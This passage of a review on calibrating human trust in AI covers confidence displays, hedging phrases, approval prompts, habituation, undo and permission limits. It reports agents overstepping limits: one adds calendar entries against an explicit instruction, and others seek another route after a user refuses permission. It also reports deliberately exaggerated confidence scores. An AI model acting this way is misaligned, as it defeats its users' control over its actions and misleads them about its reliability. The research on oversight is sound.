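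Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. These results are stronger evidence than a rise in trust ratings because the benefit showed in how the pilots flew while they also had a hard task to do.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) found that novices also follow such scores, though with a drawback. Forty-one students viewed simulated radar images for one second each, then saw an aid's confidence that a target was present, shown as a number and a coloured bar. The scores were accurate, so 75% of the images marked 75% did contain a target. With clear images, students reported a target in about 18 of 24 trials at 75% confidence, 13 at 50%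 and 8 at 25%.

High confidence ratings also led students to report targets that weren't there. With poor images, they did so in 81% of the target-free trials where the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 57% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's cue instead of looking. But a student who could make out nothing in the image would be right most often by answering "target" whenever the aid showed 75%. The false reports were a real drawback, but some of them resulted from sensible guessing.

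A detector can have several accurate percentages attached to it, and they aren't equally useful. As in the earlier fault-detector example, a high detection rate can go with mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. For an airport scanner that flags 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags, where one bag in 100 holds a threat, Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, calculate that the chance of an alarm being genuine is

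(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

In their experiment, 60 students kept a simulated drone swarm level while a detector scanned the drones' photo feeds for threats. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so they lost flying points whenever they checked the photos. Each participant worked with a less reliable and a more reliable detector, and each of three groups saw a different kind of percentage. The table lists the figure for the less reliable detector first.

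| Information shown | Values | Trusted a silent detector without checking | Combined score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74%, 90% | 47%, 80% | 10.58, 12.15 |
| Predictive values: how often an alarm is right, and how often silence is right | Alarm 54%, 78%; silence 92%, 97% | 84%, 91% | 10.97, 12.22 |
| Detection rates: share of threats flagged, and share of safe scenes left silent | Threats 87%, 93%; safe scenes 69%, 89% | 38%, 60% | 9.93, 11.38 |

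Participants who were shown detection rates did worst. To use those rates, they would have needed to know how common threats were, which nobody told them, and do the calculation above in their heads. Predictive values need no conversion, and people who saw them spent far less time checking when the detector was silent. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Du and colleagues treat 92% and 97% as the ideal rates for leaving a silent detector unchecked, because silence is correct that often. That can't be quite right, because if every silent trial carries the same 3% risk and the operator can't tell them apart, checking is worthwhile on all of them or none. The combined score is a safer guide, and on that measure predictive values did barely better than an overall success rate. The firm advice is to avoid showing detection rates alone.

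### Knowing what to doubt, with nothing better to do

Confidence scores can calibrate users' trust without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own predictions and then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

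When people saw the AI's confidence scores, they switched to the AI much more often if its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see the scores switched about equally often whether it was nearly certain or close to guessing. The scores had this effect even when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. In a smaller follow-up, charts explaining each prediction did not have this effect, but only nine people saw them.

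Yet final accuracy did not improve. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. People also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI, so when participants rightly doubted a prediction marked 55% confident, their own predictions were even less accurate.

A low score therefore helps only if the user has something to add, such as knowledge the system lacks, a second source or time to investigate. For example, an operator may be able to see a fog bank from her window. If she has only the same weather feed as the planner, she probably can't add anything, and a warning is useful mainly if she can postpone the flight or get a fresh forecast.

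Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy for AI-assisted fact-checking is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's full prediction. Once the confident cases are automated, though, showing people the predictions adds almost nothing. These results suggest that confidence scores are more useful for deciding who handles a case than for informing the person who handles it.

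Handing cases to people works only if the system can identify the ones they handle better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the software assigning the cases must be calibrated finely enough to do this, and that this is impossible when people rely on information the system can't observe. For example, the planner can't hand over foggy routes if it can't detect fog.

Hidden information can also undermine a score that looks perfectly calibrated. Suppose a system marks 90 routes as 80% likely to be right, and 72 of them are. The operator feels sure about 60 of the routes, of which 57 are right, and uneasy about the other 30, of which only 15 are right. For a route that worries her, 80% is far too high and may lead her to dismiss a justified doubt. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a proposed remedy: calibrating the scores against the user's own confidence as well. Developers would have to record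 how sure users are before they see the score, which is feasible in a trial but tiresome in daily work.

### Doubt in a language model's answer

Language models can state their confidence in ordinary words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on wrong answers and answered more accurately. The effect came mainly from first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but...", rather than impersonal ones.

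Words are a blunt instrument, however. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

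People rejected the answer almost every time it came with "I'm not 100% sure", although that phrase is compatible with being 95% sure. The results for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, even though the phrases seem interchangeable. The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the smaller gaps mean little. The large gaps are still a reason not to let a model choose its own hedges. Developers who want to express confidence in words would do better to choose a short list of phrases, test how people act on each one, and tie each to a measured range of accuracy.

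An answer several paragraphs long may also be right in some parts and wrong in others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show users which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. A second saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web. Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the first group.

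| | No scores | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%* |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

More detailed confidence information did not make people more cautious. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Scoring the reasoning steps in a diagram reduced checking. People clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The scores may not have been reliable enough for that, because the researchers deliberately left them as the model produced them, and such scores are often overconfident.

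People with whole-answer or step scores did some kinds of checking more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the other two groups showed no significant difference. But the extra checking didn't lead to more correct answers. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the scoring method and the graphic changed along with it. The whole-answer and step scores were the model's own estimates, whereas the shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word. A model choosing between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" may give each a probability near 50% although they are the same drug, while a false claim in a stock phrase may have no red shading. Some participants found the shading a helpful guide to what needed checking,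 and others called it "visual noise". Shading whole claims according to how often similar claims turn out false might work better, though this experiment didn't test it.

### Numbers, graphics and statements of limits

Few studies directly compare formats for stating confidence. The review by Abramson and colleagues includes three studies of confidence, all of which used simulated systems. One varied confidence through wording, another through numerical scores, and the third by pairing clearly right or wrong answers with expressions of confidence.

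Stating confidence as a number lets developers check it against outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expressed confidence as "times out of 10" because people tend to understand frequencies better than probabilities. But they warn that not everyone will find a number meaningful, especially in a complex task.

Graphics are quicker to read, but results vary. Du and colleagues describe a study of four ways to display the reliability of soldiers' friend-or-foe aids. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the graphic was part of the identification display, and when it was a random mesh instead of a pie chart. In another study, rings showing how likely a sonar return was to be a target did not help people tell targets from noise. Graded alarms are a compromise between a number and a plain alert. For example, the aid in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* can report "danger",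 "warning", "possible-safe" or "safe". According to Du and colleagues, people generally depend more on the higher grades, as they should.

A statement of limits, by contrast, describes a kind of task that the system does badly, such as planning routes in fog, so users can act on it before they ask for anything. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which plain-language disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations reduced overtrust. They also point out that people still accept wrong answers from the major AI services, which already warn users about mistakes. Like the figure "90% reliable", a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt.

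In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes more specific cues. The method sorts requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, into 30 types of task. For each type, it records how often each model wins and how often people call a tie. A user who asks for a travel plan would see how well the agent does on that type of task. Where ties are common, the system would take extra precautions, such as having a second model check the work. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to an unrelated one, and task-specific cues could counter this tendency.

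Gu has not tested the cues on users, and the numbers behind them are a weak measure of reliability. A model can win most of its comparisons because the other models are worse, or because its wrong answers read well. A tie may mean the question was too hard for both models or so easy that both got it right. Gu acknowledges that the tie rate does not measure true difficulty. In a real product, it would be better to base the cues on the share of past tasks of each type that the agent completed correctly.

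### Overconfidence, constant hedging and busy users

A confidence score that is too high can be worse than no score. Lee and colleagues note that people often trust an AI's judgement more when it reports high confidence, even when it is inaccurate. If the planner in the opening example marked all 100 routes "95%", the operator could not tell which 20 were doubtful and would have less reason to check.

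Developers can check before release whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their model's probabilities matched outcomes before showing anyone the probabilities. If outputs marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, the display should show 80%. Developers need to repeat the check after each update and whenever conditions change, because scores that were accurate in summer may not be accurate in a winter storm.

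Expressing too much doubt causes the opposite problem. An agent that hedges on 60 answers out of 100, including all 10 wrong ones, warns its users about every error, but 50 of its 60 hedges are needless. At first, users may reject many good answers, as the reactions to "I'm not 100% sure" suggest. Later they will probably learn to ignore the hedges, just as operators learn to ignore a detector with too many false alarms. An agent that hedged on 15 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, would leave two errors unflagged, but more than half of its hedges would be justified.

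Even a well-placed warning is useless to someone with no time to act on it. Laboratory studies probably understate this problem because they can give participants time that an operator flying twelve drones doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues, for example, made participants wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction, to encourage them to pay attention.

Busy people may gain more from learning what they can safely ignore. In Du and colleagues' experiment, better information helped participants fly because they made fewer needless checks, but it did not help them find more threats. A display for a busy operator could therefore make high-confidence routes less prominent and put the most urgent doubt at the top.

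A system should rank its doubts by expected loss, not by confidence alone. A route with 70% confidence that risks a $20 delay has an expected loss of 0.3 × $20, or $6. A route with 97% confidence that risks $5,000 of damage has an expected loss of 0.03 × $5,000, or $150. Sorting from least to most confident would put the second route last, even though its expected loss is higher.

### Should a system exaggerate?

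All of this assumes that the displayed confidence figure should be accurate, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can make better decisions when the figure is inaccurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first studied how people use advice on four tasks, such as dating a painting or identifying a city from a photograph. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise. They changed their answer or their confidence in it only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find how to distort the advice's stated confidence so that people's final answers would be best.

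The formula converts the true confidence *p* into log-odds, *A* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and then calculates the confidence to display for the recommended answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β)). With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence matches the true confidence. Raising β to 1 turns a true 60% into 80% and a true 90% into 96%, and no recommended answer is shown below 73%. The order of the scores stays the same, so users can still see which outputs are more doubtful, but the doubtful ones look much more reliable than they are.

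In new experiments with 50 people per task, accuracy generally rose more when scores were exaggerated than when they were not. Among British participants, the extra gain was 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

Exaggeration produced real gains, but on tasks that suited it. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. First-round participants who saw undistorted advice reached only 75.5%, so almost anything that made them agree more often would have helped. The benefit was smaller on tasks where the advice was less accurate. Exaggeration makes everyone behave more like user A, who accepts nearly everything, and that helps only when the system is much more accurate than its users. It would do most harm in the rare cases where the user knows better.

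Exaggerating confidence is also open to the objection that it is dishonest. An operator who sees "80%" will reasonably take it to mean that about 80 such routes in 100 are sound. She may accept that risk over empty fields but not the risk at a true 60%, so the exaggerated figure can lead her to approve a route she would have rejected. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and state that it is not suitable for practical use.

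The distortion may also stop working once people notice it. Participants could not notice it because they never learned which answers were right. An operator who sees four in ten of her "80%" routes fail will eventually notice. She will then discount every score, including the accurate ones, and the developers will have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Since people seem to revise their beliefs about an AI slowly, a short trial could show a benefit long before the loss of credibility appeared. Vodrahalli and colleagues say they did not study this kind of adaptation.

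Exaggeration may also target the wrong belief. Agarwal and colleagues found that people give an AI's prediction too little weight more often because they are overconfident in their own judgement than because they have too little confidence in the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants likewise rated their own answers well above the AI's, although a third of their own were wrong. A developer could address this overconfidence truthfully by showing the operator her own record beside the planner's. For example, the display might show that on routes like this one, the planner has been right 90 times in 100 and she has been right 70. Where she is the better judge, the same display would encourage her to overrule the planner.

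## Approval, interruption and other user controls

User controls let the user approve, change, interrupt or undo what the system does. An operator who knows she can judge a route better than the system can use that knowledge only if the software lets her change the route. User control includes at least six features, which work at different moments. The table shows how each might appear in a drone route planner.

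| Control | Example | Why it could raise trust | When it gives little real influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | "Medicine to the clinic by 15:00" | The system is working for her purpose | The planner fills gaps in the request with guesses she never sees |
| Editing the plan | Moving a waypoint | She can correct what she thinks is wrong | She can't tell what her edit will do to the flight |
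| Approving an action | Pressing "launch" | Nothing happens without her | She approves every launch |
| Interrupting | Making a drone hover | She can stop a failure before it gets worse | She isn't watching, or the drone has already dropped its parcel |
| Undoing | Restoring yesterday's schedule | A mistake costs her less | The effect is outside the software's reach |
| Setting standing limits | "Never fly over the school" | The limit rules out the worst outcomes | The rule has so many exceptions that it permits nearly everything |

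A control may raise trust because it improves results or makes failures less serious, in which case the extra trust is justified. It may also raise trust only because users feel in charge, even though the system behaves as it would have without the control.

### A little control over an imperfect forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it.

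In one experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

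A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how little control would be enough to make people choose the model. When participants couldn't change its output, 47% chose it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust the output by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Two percentiles is about a ninth of the model's average error, so the last group had almost no influence on the outcome. On average, they changed the output by only 1.33 percentiles.

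People who could modify the model also forecast more accurately, but not because of their changes. In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten forecasts. People who had to use the model unchanged did about as well as people who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and significantly better than people who could adjust it freely. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Average errors were 18.2 percentiles with the model alone, 17.9 with limited adjustments, 20.3 with free adjustments and 24.5 for people who used only their own judgement.

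The benefit of control therefore came from getting people to use the model. If using it cuts a person's error from 24.5 to 18.2 percentiles, then raising the share of people who use it from 47% to 70% cuts the average error by about 1.4 percentiles, even if their adjustments don't improve any forecasts.

Control also affected what people thought of the model. Those who had been able to modify it in the first round were more satisfied, and 30% of them chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to modify it. Part of that gap may have arisen because people in the fixed-model group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet learned how poorly they forecast.

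People are also more likely to choose a human adviser's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further study, the option to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

On this evidence, a developer could defend adding a token slider where the system clearly outperforms its users and users are told how little the slider does, as they were in these experiments. But the slider would presumably also attract people to a system they should reject. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits may do harm when users have important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an operator who can see a fog bank needs to move the route by kilometres, which a token slider wouldn't allow.

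### Editing a plan that looks right

Many AI agents write out a plan that the user can change before the agent carries it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Three were low-risk and had correct plans (setting alarms, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan). The other three had flawed plans and were judged riskier by participants in an earlier pilot (a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a television repair).

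Half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan, while the other half had to accept it. Separately, half could check each action as the agent carried out the plan and approve, comment on or replace it, so there were four groups in total.

| | No involvement | Checks actions only | Edits plan only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
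| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Trust in the plan matched its quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Correct results, currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Correct results, alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Correct results, trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involving users had no significant effect on how much they trusted the agent, whether their trust matched the quality of its work, or overall results. However, it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Editing fixed a few currency exchanges but introduced errors into alarm plans that had been correct. Checking actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Checking gave more consistent benefits than editing.

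People trusted nearly every plan they saw. In the group with no involvement, between 79% and 94% trusted each task's plan to lead to a correct outcome, while the share of outcomes that were correct ranged from 0% to 98%. This comparison is fairer than the official score for matched trust. That score counts participants as right to trust the plan for Japan because experts rated it highly, even though the agent then almost always got the trip wrong.

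He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible. Every plan had tidy numbered steps and covered most of what the user had asked for. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one participant wrote. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Participants could read the whole plan, agree with it and still miss this flaw, because spotting it required knowing how the agent would turn the text into actions. Those who noticed during the exchange that a transaction was missing couldn't go back and add a step.

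Being involved also increased people's mental demand and frustration. It made them less confident in the plan and its execution, but no better at telling good plans from bad. On all three tasks where the plan was already correct, editing lowered its average quality. A newer agent would make far fewer mistakes and produce more correct plans, which strengthens the case against encouraging people to edit everything.

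Users still need to be able to change a plan when they know something the agent doesn't, such as which airline they prefer. He et al. propose showing the action that each step would lead to, so that people can see what their edits would do. Without such help, the usefulness of a control depends on how well the user can spot errors. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin et al.'s first study could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions, but most still accepted a wrong price for the aquarium passes.

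### When the agent doesn't ask

People care much more about approving some actions than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each of five tasks from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
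|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this as a concern. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had asked before acting.

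They argue that irreversibility and visibility to other people, more than high stakes, made students withdraw trust. Students were relaxed about the assignment task, even though submitting the wrong assignment would have been worse than sending a clumsy email. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The comparison mostly shows that people mind an agent acting more than they mind it advising, as Li and colleagues found when they pooled studies of AI acceptance. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. No group saw a preview, so the study can't show how much trust a preview would have preserved.

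A second experiment, reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), kept the agent's results correct and varied whether it asked before acting. Thirty people read written accounts of a user's week with an agent. In one account, the user takes a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent asks first. On Day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

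Trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent began overstepping the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In the sequence where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

The agent had broken an explicit instruction, which is good evidence that it might break another, so such a large drop is understandable even though the action was harmless. But participants only read short accounts of an agent handling someone else's calendar, and didn't live with one for months. The accounts contained little except whether the agent asked, so participants had few other grounds for their ratings. This makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

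### What usage data show

How people use approval controls after many requests differs from what they say they want. Most of the data on this comes from coding agents, and much of it from companies describing their own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

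Anthropic interprets this to mean that users change strategy as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with several less favourable ones.

Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Automatic approval may have risen partly because people discovered the setting.

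Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had already got enough help in 7%. Claude classified the interruptions, because Anthropic doesn't read the sessions.

Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and many turns presumably contain nothing worth stopping, so this isn't evidence of neglect. To find out whether users were supervising well, Anthropic would need to compare how often they interrupt when the agent is going wrong with how often they do so when it is doing fine.

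### Prompts that people stop reading

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic presented the figure as a sign that people click without reading, while arguing that an automated check should replace most of these prompts in its own product.

The 97% approval rate can't establish that by itself, because a system that mostly makes sensible requests would get a high approval rate even from careful reviewers. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

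An experiment in the same article is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, their acceptance rates for safe and dangerous commands differed by only about 11 percentage points. The gap for user A, who accepts nearly everything, is 10 points. The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

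The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. That is a weaker explanation for the drop in refusals within sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unless the testers who saw the most prompts were careless to begin with, this drop is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it.

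Other evidence suggests that habit explains some of what looks like growing trust. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when deadlines were close. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. Each reviewer's approval rate for this code rose on average from 30.1% in early reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while the effort they put into comments fell. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient. Better code from the agents could explain some of the rise, though the rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time. Counting the bugs that reviewers let through would show more directly whether they had become less careful.

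*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but the result still casts doubt on whether warnings will make people read the prompts.

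Uninformative prompts contribute to poor approval decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. A typical prompt shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effect. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports show that some people had no real chance to make a good decision, but because they cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

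People seem to engage more when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives them something to have an opinion about. But participants in the study by He and colleagues also engaged with their plans and made several of them worse, so the 39% is evidence that users pay attention to plans, not necessarily that they judge them well.

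### Undo and standing limits

Undo lets the user judge the result of an action without having to predict it. She can let the agent reorganise a folder, look at the result and put everything back if she dislikes it. Because errors are easier to reverse, she needs less trust to hand over the task, much as Webb and Hunt's robots require less trust when they have less autonomy.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Participants in the planning experiment asked for an undo button in the plan editor. But none of these studies compares the same agent with and without undo, so its effects on trust and on how carefully people check the agent's work are unknown. People who can easily undo an agent's actions might reasonably check its work less.

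Undo works only if the user notices the problem while a reversal is still possible. A deleted file that nobody misses for six months may be gone from the backups too. Developers can make some irreversible actions reversible for a while, for example by having the agent hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Interruption also has limits, because stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. An interrupted drone needs somewhere safe to hover, and a travel-booking agent that stops after booking the flight but before booking the hotel leaves the user without a place to stay.

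Standing limits save people from making the same decision repeatedly. Pochampally and colleagues recommend setting them by type of action, so that an agent could search files freely but always ask before sending email. In Wu and colleagues' survey, however, the autonomy that developers reported granting varied much more from person to person than from one activity to another. The likely reason is that most development activities carry similar risks, since a developer can usually discard bad code, whereas emailing a professor and searching a folder carry very different risks. A product that does both kinds of work needs a default for each type of action, which users can adjust.

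People who write their own permission rules while prompts keep interrupting them tend to write loose ones. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. Such rules make users feel they have configured a limit but give them very little protection.

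*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents usually look for another way to finish the job after a user refuses permission. That helps if the user objected only to a particular command. If she objected to the whole idea, the agent can respect every permission setting and still do what she didn't want. When a user refuses permission, the software should therefore let her choose between "find another way" and "don't do this at all".

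### How often to ask

One reason to request approval frequently is that it is hard to know in advance which steps matter. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions will proceed without asking whenever it fails to recognise one. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but if the file contains a password and the agent later posts it somewhere, the disclosure can't be undone. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. New users may want frequent requests for another reason, which is that they can learn what the agent does by approving its steps one by one. Where actions are few and serious, as when an operator launches a dozen drones in a shift, asking every time adds almost no work.

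However, there is evidence that frequent approval prompts stop working. They take up time, and people learn to approve them by habit. They can also make an organisation believe that a person is checking when nobody is. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits when its agent runs for longer without stopping, so its view isn't neutral, but independent evidence on habituation supports it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

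The expected benefit of a prompt depends on the damage it might prevent. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong, people catch 13.6% of the bad ones, and each prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth about 15 cents. If a bad action would do $5,000 of permanent damage, the prompt saves an average of 5,000 × 0.001 × 0.136, or 68 cents, and is worth showing. If the user could reverse the action for $20, the prompt saves about a quarter of a cent, which is less than it costs. Showing this second prompt also makes people a little less likely to read the first.

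Asking only before irreversible steps would remove nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Claude classified those actions one at a time, so the estimate would miss harm that builds up over several steps. Cursor, which also makes a coding tool, has moved in this direction. It reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user, but that figure doesn't show whether those were the chats that needed an interruption.

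Showing fewer prompts would help, but not enough. Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to grow tired. The remaining prompts therefore have to be easier to judge. For example, "Run this script?" could become "This will delete 214 files. There is no backup." *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

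An agent could save its minor questions for the end of a task and interrupt only when waiting would do harm. In Oh and colleagues' study, people accepted 26.7% of offers of correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 97.8% of offers of help prepared overnight, even though the overnight work needed correcting. When immediate help would have taken just ten minutes to review and conflicted with nothing else, 64.4% still preferred to have it later.

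Developers can test whether their approval prompts work by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. They would tell users that some prompts are tests, occasionally show a dangerous command that the software will never run, and count how many users refuse it. If the refusal rate falls as the number of prompts rises, the product is showing prompts too often.

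## Human-like design, labels and other surface cues

A face, a friendly manner or the label "trustworthy" usually changes only how people see a system, whereas approval prompts and undo buttons limit what it can do without its user. For example, a drone route planner can produce the same routes whether it presents them as plain text or in the warm voice of a character called Alex.

Some human-like features also carry information. English speakers often let their voice rise at the end of an answer they are unsure of. A planner whose voice rose only for doubtful routes would show its confidence in a form people already know.

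### A voice that signals doubt

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) test the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. In this model, trust is people's confidence that they can predict when automation will fail. Users compare what the system does with what they expected. Their confidence in their next prediction rises if the two match and falls if they don't, but either way they learn more about when the system works. By this definition, an operator who knows that her planner always fails in fog can have high trust in it while rejecting every foggy route. This definition is closer to calibrated trust than to the attitude most questionnaires measure.

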